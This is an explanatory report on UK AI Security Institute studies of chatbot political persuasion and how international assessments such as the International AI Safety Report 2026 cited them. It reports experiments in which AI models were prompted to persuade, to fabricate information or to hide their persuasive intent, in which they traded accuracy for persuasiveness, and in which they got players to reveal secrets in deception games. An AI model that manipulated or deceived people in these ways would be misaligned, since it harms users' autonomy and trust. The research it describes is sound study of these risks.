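# How government studies of AI persuasion have been used in policy and international risk assessments

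## The government studies, and what counts as policy use

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe or do. Mostly it involves chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to hold a conversation on almost any subject. Unlike a leaflet or a television advertisement, which makes the same case to everyone, a chatbot can answer the objections of the person typing to it, and one operator can run thousands of such conversations at once. Researchers can test whether this amounts to a serious political force, and since 2025 some of the largest tests have come from a research institute inside the British government, working with universities. How far legislators and regulators have used the results, and how far international risk assessments have drawn on them, is a separate question, and the answer depends on what counts as use.

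The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff, and its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, so informing policymakers is part of its job. One of its groups, the Human Influence team, studies what AI can get people to do. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews the team's first two years of work, covering dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. The team prefers randomised controlled trials, which assign people at random to a treatment or comparison group so that later differences between the groups can be attributed to the treatment. In a talk, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a team member called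 such trials the gold standard. The speaker also described work alongside the persuasion studies in which 16,000 people played deception games with AI systems, and the systems were better than humans at getting the players to reveal secrets.

### The 2025 *Science* study

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the persuasion experiments, which covered 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The paper appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. The team had released a preprint, a version circulated before a journal accepts it, in July as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Policy documents written in the autumn of 2025 could therefore cite only the preprint.

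The researchers ran three online experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant passed a short writing test, was randomly assigned a political issue, rated their agreement with statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained the rating in their own words. They then had a typed conversation with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position. Participants had to complete at least two turns to be paid and could take up to ten. Most went well past the minimum, and the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same statements again.

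People's ratings can change between the first and second time they are asked for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so the studies include a control group that has no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between the two groups at the end. It is usually given in percentage points (pp), which here are points on the 0–100 scale. An effect of 10 pp means that average agreement was ten points higher than it would otherwise have been. This could reflect a small change in many people or a large change in a few, so it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

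The study also randomized which model each participant talked to, which of eight rhetorical strategies the model followed, and whether it had personal information about the participant. This let the team separate the effects of the "levers" in the paper's title. The models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced available in May 2025.

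The team also used AI to measure accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the transcripts, and a version of the same model with web search scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages by hand, and their accuracy scores agreed well with the model's, with a correlation of 0.84. All 198 messages came from conversations with one model, though, so trusting the scores for the other models means assuming the method works for them too.

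The average persuasive effect across all conditions was 9.4 pp, and 15.2 pp among people who initially disagreed with the position. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations in which the mix of model, prompt, training and personal data most favoured persuasion. In those conversations, the effect was 15.9 pp overall and 26.5 pp among initial opponents. David Rand, one of the two senior authors, rounds the last figure to 25 points for "opposition voters" in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). These "opposition voters" were people who disagreed with a statement about policy, and the experiment measured their opinion of that statement, not which party they would vote for.

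Two side tests help show how seriously to take the averages. Talking to an AI was more persuasive than reading a 200-word AI-written message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. When the researchers followed up with some participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained. The change was therefore more than a polite answer given on the day, though most of it had faded.

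The comparisons between levers are the part of the study with most to offer a regulator:

| What the researchers compared | Difference in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Prompt to supply facts and evidence, against a bare instruction to be persuasive | +2.3 pp |
| Open-source models with a persuasion "reward model", against the same models without | +2.3 pp |
| Commercial models with the reward model, against the same models without | +0.6 pp |
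| GPT-4o as of March 2025, against GPT-4o as of August 2024 | +3.5 pp |
| A tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model | +1.6 pp |
| Personal information about the participant, against none | +0.4 pp |

The team tried two forms of post-training, the stage at which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from bulk text. Training a model to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations brought no significant gain. In the second form, the researchers trained another model, the reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the reader. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, level with or above the August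 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government that monitored only the largest models would therefore miss small models made persuasive in this way.

Larger models were more persuasive when the team held post-training constant. Among commercial models, which differ in post-training as well as in size, it found no reliable link between scale and persuasion. The two versions of GPT-4o show why, since they are thought to be equally large but differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 percentage points that the study's fitted curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. That prediction extends a straight line beyond the data, so it is less certain than the gap between the two versions, which was measured directly.

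The abstract's figures for post-training and prompting, "as much as 51 and 27%", are relative gains, but in a summary they can be mistaken for points on the scale. The 27% gain, from 8.3 to 10.6 pp, came from telling the model to focus on facts and evidence. Moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins with long and sympathetic listening, are well regarded among campaigners but did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Personalisation, a major worry since the Cambridge Analytica affair, added less than one point by every method, even when the model was given the participant's age, party, ideology and reasons for their view.

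The successful conditions all produced more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 percentage points, and claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, notes that the 2025 *Nature* study, a university experiment with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, pointed to the same mechanism.

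The models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. They were fairly accurate overall, with 81% of their claims scoring above 50. But when prompted to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other prompts, and GPT-4.5 dropped from 70% to 56% in one of the experiments. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

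The evidence leans against the idea that lies persuade better than truth. In one arm of the second experiment, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, and the share of inaccurate claims rose but the persuasive effect did not. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary for general readers, explicitly warns against concluding that lies work better, and suggests that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of reliable ones. A policy document would therefore be wrong to cite the study for the claim that "misinformation persuades", but about right to cite it for a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy.

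The researchers paid everyone who took part, and they doubt that many people would sit through dense political argument with a chatbot unpaid. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) measured a far smaller effect when a chatbot covertly argued its case during everyday use.

### Why some accounts say 42,000 people and others 77,000

AISI's summary reports over 76,000 participants, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, report nearly 77,000. Simon, an Oxford academic who works on the social effects of AI, gives "more than 42,000" for the same study. The larger figures come from adding the three experiments' samples (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812), which counts a person once for each experiment they joined. The smaller figure is most probably the number of different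 people.

Later papers from the same group make this reading plausible, since they report the number of people separately from the number of responses or conversations, and the gap can be wide. One had 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, and another had 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AISI's total of "over 80,000" for two years of research also fits, because if the *Science* study alone had used 77,000 different people, almost nobody would be left for the dozens of other studies. The effect sizes do not depend on which count is used. Still, "77,000 people" is probably an overstatement, and documents that give 42,000 and 77,000 are describing the same study.

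### Voters' knowledge, political action and expert rivals

Nine weeks before the *Science* paper came out, AISI published a more reassuring study, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* It describes a survey of 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election and randomised trials with 2,858 people. In the survey, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to look up information relevant to their vote, which AISI estimates is equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. In the trials, participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, and the changes were almost exactly the same size with either tool. This held even when the researchers prompted the chatbots to be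 persuasive. AISI concluded that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated".

The two results are compatible. People who look something up can come away better informed on average, while a chatbot instructed to argue one side can change their opinions, and most of the persuasive models' claims in the *Science* experiments were accurate. But a minister who wanted to reassure the public could cite one result and a campaigner who wanted new law could cite the other, although both came from the same institute in the same autumn.

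Both studies measured opinions, but the group's April 2026 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), measured actions. Chatbots asked participants to sign genuine petitions from British organisations, on subjects from proportional representation to pig welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate page, entered a name and email address and agreed to receive updates. The share of participants who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in a control group who chatted about something neutral in the first experiment, and 19.7 points higher in the second. Donations out of a small bonus also rose by about 8 pence in the first experiment.

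The researchers detected no link between how much a version of the chatbot shifted attitudes and how many petition signatures it got. Packing a conversation with facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing minds but came last of eight for petitions, at 16.2 pp. A prompt that let the model mix all the techniques came first, at 23.7 pp. In exploratory analyses, attitudes moved mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that results from attitude experiments may generalise poorly to behaviour. This criticism applies to most of the field, including their own earlier *Science* paper, and limits what a regulator can infer from that paper about voting or protest. They acknowledge that signing a petition itself takes little effort.

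Many rules on AI try to separate persuasion, which in the strict sense offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from harmful manipulation, which works by deception or without their full awareness. In the petition experiments, the models were instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. The participants knew they were in a study and received an explanation afterwards, so nobody came to harm, but the conversations were closer to manipulation than the word "persuasion" in the title suggests.

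*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The humans included ordinary Prolific users, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their persuasive effect was 8.3 percentage points. The AI systems' effect was 4.6 points larger than the debaters' and 8.2 points larger than the ordinary users'.

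The researchers next gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters used more facts, but the AI stayed 4.1 pp ahead. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 pp, and the number of claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12. The advantage therefore seems to come from volume, which fits the *Science* results, and to be limited to typed conversation, because an AI could not deliver 300 words in a second on a doorstep or over the phone.

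In the last of the four experiments, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased giving by 6.6 pence in the pound and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers were working in an unfamiliar medium, a paid survey, rather than face to face on the street.

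A revised version of the paper adds a follow-up from September 2026 that somewhat weakens its headline result. Five to ten months after the original conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations after four and a half months. Citations of the paper from the summer of 2026 predate these figures.

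### Mixed authorship

"Government studies" is a convenient label but only partly accurate. The 2025 *Science* study has ten authors, five of whom list AISI as an affiliation in the preprint, and two of those five also list Oxford. The others come from Oxford, the London School of Economics (LSE), Stanford and MIT. Kobi Hackenburg of AISI and Oxford is joint lead author with Ben Tappin of the LSE, and Christopher Summerfield, also of AISI and Oxford, is joint senior author with Rand of MIT. AISI, Oxford and MIT each reviewed the research ethics. The team used a supercomputer in Bristol funded by AISI's parent department, and Tappin had support from the Leverhulme Trust, a private charity.

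AISI's share of the authors is larger in the later papers. The April 2026 study has five authors, four of whom list AISI as an affiliation. One of the four, Luke Hewitt, also lists Stanford. AISI's board gave the study ethical approval. The June 2026 study has eight authors, five of whom list AISI. A study can reasonably be called a government study if at least one author works for a government AI institute. All three papers easily meet this loose definition, and they would also count as university studies if one university author were enough.

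Descriptions of the *Science* study vary by source. AISI calls it "AISI's study" and then credits its university colleagues. Hackenburg and Margetts, writing on the Oxford Internet Institute's website, call it a joint study by the institute and AISI. AIhub presents it as a paper on which Rand collaborated with colleagues at AISI. None of these descriptions is false, but they make it harder to tell whether a government name gave the findings extra weight, since an official who found the paper through Oxford may hardly have noticed the government's part in it.

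### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Scholars have studied how officials use research since the 1970s, when the American sociologist Carol Weiss began to argue that decision-makers rarely take the answer to a problem directly from a study. She found that research more often changes how people think about a problem gradually, over years and as ideas pass between many people, until nobody can say which study was responsible. Weiss called this "enlightenment". The literature on this idea commonly separates three kinds of use, and the persuasion studies can illustrate each. All of the examples that follow are invented.

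In instrumental use, evidence directly changes a decision. Suppose an election regulator is about to adopt a draft rule that forbids campaign chatbots from using voters' personal data. Its staff then read a study which found that personalisation adds less than one point to the persuasive effect, so they replace the draft with a rule that requires campaigns to check the chatbot's factual claims.

In conceptual use, evidence changes how people understand a problem, even if it does not lead to a particular decision. For example, a parliamentary committee might begin an inquiry convinced that the danger lies in ever larger models, then start asking witnesses about post-training and small models that anyone can download. Its understanding of the risk would have changed, even if its recommendations were the same as they would have been without the evidence.

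Symbolic use means citing evidence to support a position one already holds. For example, a minister might promise to ban political chatbots during the month before an election. A week after the announcement, an adviser finds the 26.5 pp figure and adds it to a press release. The study makes the policy look better founded but does not change it. This is not necessarily dishonest, because the minister may be right and the evidence may support the ban.

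"Uptake" here means any traceable use of a finding, from a bare citation to a changed decision. Most traceable uptake is citation, which is modest evidence. A citation shows that the drafter knew of the study by a certain date, and often which findings they thought worth repeating. For example, a drafter who quotes 26.5 pp without its conditions has made a different choice from one who quotes 9.4 pp. But a citation alone cannot show that the drafter read past the abstract, or that the text would have been different without the study. The regulator and the minister in the invented examples above might well have written identical footnotes. Telling such cases apart requires further evidence, such as an earlier draft that lacks the point or a stated reason that rests on the finding.

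A missing citation is even weaker evidence, especially for AISI. Its staff work in the same department as many of the officials who write British AI policy, and can pass on a result in a briefing or meeting that leaves no public record. University researchers can also brief officials, but they usually have less access. A count of references may therefore understate the influence of the government studies inside the UK government, and nobody outside can estimate by how much. A footnote citing an article in *Science* also normally gives names, a title and a journal but not the authors' employers, so even a prominent citation may not show whether the person who wrote it thought of the work as the government's.

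## International scientific reports on AI

Among international assessments, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows the clearest influence of the *Science* study. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the report for policymakers, reviewing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them. It came out on 3 February 2026, and its findings were to inform a summit in India later that month, according to the launch announcement, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026).

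Seven pages of the report concern influence and manipulation. They cite the study eight times, twice as often as any other source. The report covers only evidence that appeared before December 2025, so it uses the July preprint. The reference list gives the preprint's ten authors, title and web address, but does not show that five of them have a post at a British government institute.

### Who makes the International AI Safety Report

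The series began with the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government commissioned it, the Crown owns the text, and the recommended citation lists AISI's parent department as the institution. AISI also supplies some of the secretariat staff who run the process. The credits list five people from Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and nine from AISI, none of whom is an author of the *Science* study.

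On paper, the British role is administrative. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has ultimate responsibility for it. More than 30 people, most of them from universities and research institutes, helped write it and had full discretion over the content. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior academic advisers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated the panel's members. The panel gives only technical feedback, the writers decide which comments to accept, and the report recommends no policies.

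Three of the study's ten authors took part in this process. Helen Margetts of Oxford was one of 24 senior advisers, and Kobi Hackenburg and Luke Hewitt were among the informal reviewers. Such overlap is to be expected in a small field, where the people best able to check a draft tend to be those whose work it cites. Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, and Cameron Jones, a member of the writing group, also have papers among the section's references, and Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed a document that cites both companies many times. The credits don't show whether any of the three commented on the passages about their own paper. But the writers could easily have consulted them, which makes some loose figures in the section harder to explain.

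Outside sources attribute the report differently. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, a summary for security professionals, names AISI as the publisher. *International AI safety report 2026*, a page the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) last updated in June 2026, credits independent experts. Someone who read only the first description might take everything in the report for AISI's view. The second gives readers little reason to connect the report with the British government.

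### The eight citations

Bengio and colleagues begin the section by distinguishing manipulation from rational persuasion. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about where to draw the line, and they discuss both. The *Science* study measured persuasion, but it is listed in a table of "model manipulation capabilities", so readers who go straight to the table will see it under the more alarming term.

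The section first cites the study as one of nine that support the statement that AI-generated content can significantly change people's opinions and behaviour. The table then lists it with 76,977 participants, conversations of two or more turns and an effect of +12 percentage points. The section's only chart of experimental results also comes from the study, and plots persuasiveness against the computing power used to train each model. Citing this chart, the text states without qualification that persuasiveness increases with the scale of the model. A later passage, on changes in coming years, cites the study for an estimated increase of about 1.8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute.

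In the same passage, Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on personalisation mixed, because two papers found gains of about 3 percentage points while the *Science* study and two others found small effects or none. Part of this disagreement is an ongoing dispute between two teams. Matz and Teeny co-wrote one of the papers that found a gain, and one of the papers on the other side is a published reply to them by Hackenburg and Margetts. The word "mixed" also doesn't convey how precise the largest experiment was. Hackenburg and colleagues found a small but real gain from personal information of 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64.

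Bengio and colleagues cite the study and one other paper for the finding that models become more persuasive when developers train them on whether users were convinced. This fairly describes the study's reward model, but they do not say how large the effect was.

The remaining two citations are in a paragraph on gaps in the evidence. One concerns whether AI can instil false beliefs as easily as true ones, which Bengio and colleagues treat as unsettled. The other is in a sentence that lists the study among those that have "demonstrated the durability and robustness" of AI influence. The study itself calls its result "durable", but about three-fifths of GPT-4o's effect had gone after a month. A policymaker who read only that sentence would probably imagine a longer-lasting effect.

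### How often the section cites each experiment

Bengio and colleagues present the table's seven rows as a representative sample of experiments. The six other than the *Science* study vary a great deal.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared how far AI systems and people could shift participants' answers to trivia questions when money was at stake. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) had a chatbot argue with people who believed conspiracy theories. Anthropic's *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (Benton, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) measured how many more errors people made in realistic tasks with very long documents when a model tried to mislead them.

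Two of the other studies used written text without conversation. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared AI text with real covert propaganda. *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested short political messages from many models. Finally, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) gave people a writing assistant with a slant, and fewer than 30% of them noticed the slant.

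| Experiment | Participants | AI effect | Human comparison | Citations in the section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (the *Science* study) | 76,977 | +12 pp | none | 8 |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 1,242 | +17 pp | +9 pp | 4 |
| Costello and colleagues | 2,190 | −16.5 pp | none | 3 |
| Benton and colleagues | 108 | +40 pp (error rate) | none | 3 |
| Jakesch and colleagues | 1,506 | +13 pp | none | 2 |
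| Hackenburg, Tappin, Röttger and colleagues | 25,982 | +9 pp | +8 pp | 2 |
| Goldstein and colleagues | 8,221 | +21.2 pp | +23 pp | 2 |

The counts cover only the section on influence and manipulation, including the table and captions. Bengio and colleagues warn that effects in different rows are not comparable because the experiments measured different things.

The study's lead of eight citations to four narrows when only citations to a single work are counted. Five of the eight cite it alongside one to eight other works. Three cite it alone: the table row, the chart and the 1.8 percentage-point estimate. The trivia and conspiracy experiments are each cited alone twice.

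The study's size and breadth could easily account for the rest. It has nearly twice as many participants as the other six studies combined, and still has more even if the number of distinct people is nearer 42,000. It also tested model size, training, personal data, prompts and persistence in one design, so it is relevant under more headings than an experiment on conspiracy theories. Comparisons with similar studies would be needed to tell whether government authorship added anything.

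A high count also does not mean the study shaped the main conclusion. The executive summary has two sentences on influence and manipulation. The first states that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at changing beliefs. The *Science* study cannot support that sentence because, as the table shows, it had no human persuaders. The evidence comes from studies by Schoenegger, Goldstein and other university researchers. AISI's comparison with debaters and canvassers came out four months too late to be included.

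### The asterisk for industry, and none for government

Of the seven rows, only the one for Anthropic's sabotage experiment has an asterisk in the original. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk on every "industry-affiliated" reference, which they define as a paper published by a for-profit AI company or with more than half of its authors at such a company. The asterisk appears in the reference list and beside each citation in the text.

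There is no such mark for governments. Entries from the FBI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI's parent department carry no symbol, but they name the agency as the author. The entry for the *Science* study lists individual authors and looks like any other academic preprint. The text introduces the compute estimate with "one study suggests", and the section never mentions AISI. Bengio and colleagues do name the institute in a later chapter, on how societies can prepare for harm from AI, as the source of research grants of up to £200,000.

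Extending the rule to governments would not have covered the study, because AISI accounts for exactly half of its authors and the rule requires more than half. The extended rule would cover the institute's two papers from 2026.

The case for marking industry papers is stronger, because a company that tests its own product has a financial interest in the result. AISI sells nothing, but it has an interest in governments taking AI risks seriously, and its staff help to run the report in which its research appears. This is a modest conflict of interest, and the report could disclose it with one more symbol.

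### Where the two numbers came from

The table row pairs two mismatched figures. The 76,977 participants took part in three experiments, and the average persuasive effect across everything the researchers tested was 9.4 pp. The only persuasive effect in the paper's results that rounds to 12 is the 11.76 pp that Hackenburg and colleagues report for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. That model featured only in the third experiment, which had 19,812 participants and also tested three other models. Bengio and colleagues do not explain their choice, so the match is an inference, but it is hard to see another source for the number.

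The entry "76,977 participants, +12 pp" reads like an average for the whole study, and as an average it is too high by more than a quarter. A table of capabilities can reasonably show the best ordinary model's result instead of an average that includes very small models, and this one leaves out the larger figures of 15.9 and 26.5 percentage points.

The choice also affects how the row compares with the one for single political messages, which shows +9 pp. In the table, conversation appears to add about three points. If the conversation row had shown 9.4 pp, it would have appeared to add almost nothing. Neither comparison is sound, because the experiments used different models and issues. The proper test is the *Science* study's own comparison with written messages, where the gap was 2.9 pp for GPT-4o and 3.6 pp for GPT-4.5. The difference in the table is roughly right, but only by coincidence.

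The 1.8 pp estimate is easier to trace. The researchers calculated how much persuasiveness rose with each tenfold increase in training compute, and they did so for three groups of models:

| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models together, the analysis planned in advance | +1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models to which the researchers gave identical post-training | +1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
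| Models with their developers' own post-training | +0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Bengio and colleagues cited the middle row without saying that it applies only to models with identical post-training. That row is the right one for isolating the effect of size, because identical post-training removes the main rival explanation. However, they used it in a passage about the future, where the models that matter will come from companies that do their own post-training. The researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness for models of that kind. When the researchers made projections beyond the largest current models, they used the 1.59 percentage points from the top row.

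By the estimates used in the study, Grok-3 took about 12 times as much compute to train as GPT-4o. If each tenfold increase in compute added 1.8 percentage points (pp) of persuasive effect, Grok-3 would have been about 2 pp more persuasive than GPT-4o. Instead, it was 2.7 pp less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, which took more than five times as much compute as GPT-4o, was also less persuasive than that version. The March 2025 GPT-4o, which probably supplied the +12 pp in the table, is therefore one of the best counterexamples to the 1.8 pp figure given a few pages later.

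Neither number was widely repeated afterwards. Bengio and colleagues left both out of their executive summary. Its entry on persuasion has no figures, while its entry on cyberattacks includes the result that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a competition. Other writers' summaries of the report led with different subjects. Security Management's summary opens with deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leads with AI's performance in mathematics and science, then highlights the 23% of leading biological AI tools with high potential for misuse and the agents that reached the top 5% in hacking contests. A law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, does give influence and manipulation their own heading, following the original report's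 structure.

A wrong number in a table does little harm unless the drafter of the next document takes the row at face value and writes that a trial of 77,000 people found a 12-point shift.

### Model size in, accuracy out

The preprint's abstract ranks post-training and prompting above personalisation and greater scale. The International AI Safety Report omits this ranking and stresses model size much more than the study did. It gives model size a sentence, a chart and a number. It credits post-training for persuasion as one of two factors in a single sentence, without a number, and mentions prompting only in a word in the notes to the table.

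The report's emphasis on model size is at odds with one of its main themes. Bengio and colleagues write in the opening pages that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. The *Science* study found the same pattern in persuasion, but the report doesn't use it as an example. The report also cites the paper on single messages, which has "diminishing returns" to model size in its title, but for its comparison with human writers and not for that finding. The two papers can both be right, since size may matter more in conversation than in a short text, but a reader would want to know that the evidence is divided.

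The chart's caption has a smaller problem. It describes people as "more likely to change their beliefs" after interacting with models trained with more compute, but the chart plots the average change in belief, which does not show how many people changed their beliefs.

The summary box at the head of the section attributes possible future gains to better capabilities, greater dependence among users and training on user feedback, and does not mention model size. An official who read only the box would get a more balanced view than one who studied the chart, and would be less likely to think that monitoring the largest models is enough.

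Nowhere in the seven pages do Bengio and colleagues mention that greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy, although this is in the study's abstract. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, for example, was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The table reports the newer version's persuasive effect but not its lower accuracy.

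The reward model had a milder version of the same problem, cutting the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points on the open models. Training on successful past conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points. Newer models were not reliably more accurate. GPT-4.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 points higher than that of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

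These results bear directly on a defence against manipulation that the section does discuss, which is training models to be truthful. Bengio and colleagues object that developers would first have to define truth, a problem they call thorny. The study's automated fact-checking offered a workable but partial answer. It suggests that a regulator could measure whether a persuasive chatbot gets its facts right without settling what truth is.

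Bengio and colleagues also leave out the explanation for the models' success. They write that there is limited understanding of how AI manipulation works, and they cite the *Science* study in the same sentence. Yet the study's main contribution was an explanation, namely that models persuade by making many checkable claims in a conversation. This explanation is open to doubt, since the link between claims and persuasion is partly a correlation across conditions, but omitting it understates what researchers knew by the end of 2025. The most likely reason is lack of space, as the section covers emotional dependence, fraud, propaganda and sycophancy (the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users) in seven pages with about a hundred references. A finding about political conversations may have seemed too specialised.

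### What changed after January 2025

The first edition came out in January 2025, six months before the preprint, so it could not have drawn on the study. Bengio and colleagues report that by the second edition, evidence that AI can produce manipulative content had grown, and newer research suggested that people find AI more persuasive when they interact with it for longer and in more personal ways. They also report that researchers had shifted their attention from the mass production of misleading content to subtler dangers, such as flattery and the exploitation of users' emotions, and that weekly ChatGPT users had risen from 200 million to 700 million.

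The *Science* study fits the first of these changes but little else. The paragraph describing the new developments cites nearly a dozen sources, but not this study. The study's finding that personal data added less than half a point also seems at odds with the point about "more personal" interaction. The two may not conflict, since having a warm relationship with a chatbot is different from talking to one that knows a person's age and party, and the study tested only the latter.

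In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues remain cautious about effects outside the laboratory, finding little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread there or that it works better than human-made content. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little sign that people had shared the material widely. In one company's data, only about 1% of the social media content that fact-checkers flagged as misleading was AI-generated. There are also reasons to expect weaker effects than in experiments. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, real opinions have consequences that survey answers lack, and most people hear from more than one side. The study expresses similar caution, and its findings give no grounds for dropping it.

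The second edition also lists seven notable developments since the first, including biological weapons and cyberattacks but not persuasion. The same is true of the "year of change" that Bengio and colleagues describe in their conclusion. In the terms of scholarship on research use, this is conceptual use at most. The study gave Bengio and colleagues better numbers for a risk they already recognised, but they did not revise their view of how serious it was. The report makes no recommendations, so instrumental use could only have come later, when a government acted on it.

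### The United Nations and the OECD

The UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel in 2025, and the panel's first assessment is the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, had worked on the International AI Safety Report, which cites the *Science* study eight times. At least two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to that report.

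The executive summary does not visibly draw on the study. The panel writes that AI makes it easier to produce and target persuasive content at scale, and that this gradually erodes the integrity of the information on which public trust and democratic debate depend. It gives no effect size and mentions no experiment, though it uses research findings elsewhere in the summary, such as how quickly the length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling.

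The wording also reflects little of what AISI and its partners found. They tested how much a conversation can persuade someone already taking part in it, not how much persuasive content reaches the public. "Target" fits their results poorly if it means tailoring arguments to the individual, which was the least effective method in the study. It fits better if it means finding the right audience, but the experiment did not test that.

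On elections, the panel goes further than the International AI Safety Report. The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust* quotes the panel on "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes". Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or especially effective. The two differ more in emphasis than in substance, since a few elections could have been badly affected even if the problem is still rare. The persuasion experiments provide no evidence for or against the panel's claim about deepfakes, because they tested typed conversation rather than fabricated images and recordings.

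The division of labour between the two bodies may explain some of this. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left wider effects on society to assessments such as the UN's. The UN panel also describes its report as preliminary and plans to add thematic briefs as the field develops.

The OECD's connection with the study is indirect. It nominated an expert to the panel that advised on the International AI Safety Report, which cites the persuasion research. It also developed four scenarios for the 2026 edition about AI capabilities in general, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress by 2030. This involvement is much weaker evidence that the OECD has used the research than a citation in its own guidance to governments would be.

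## The UK government and Parliament

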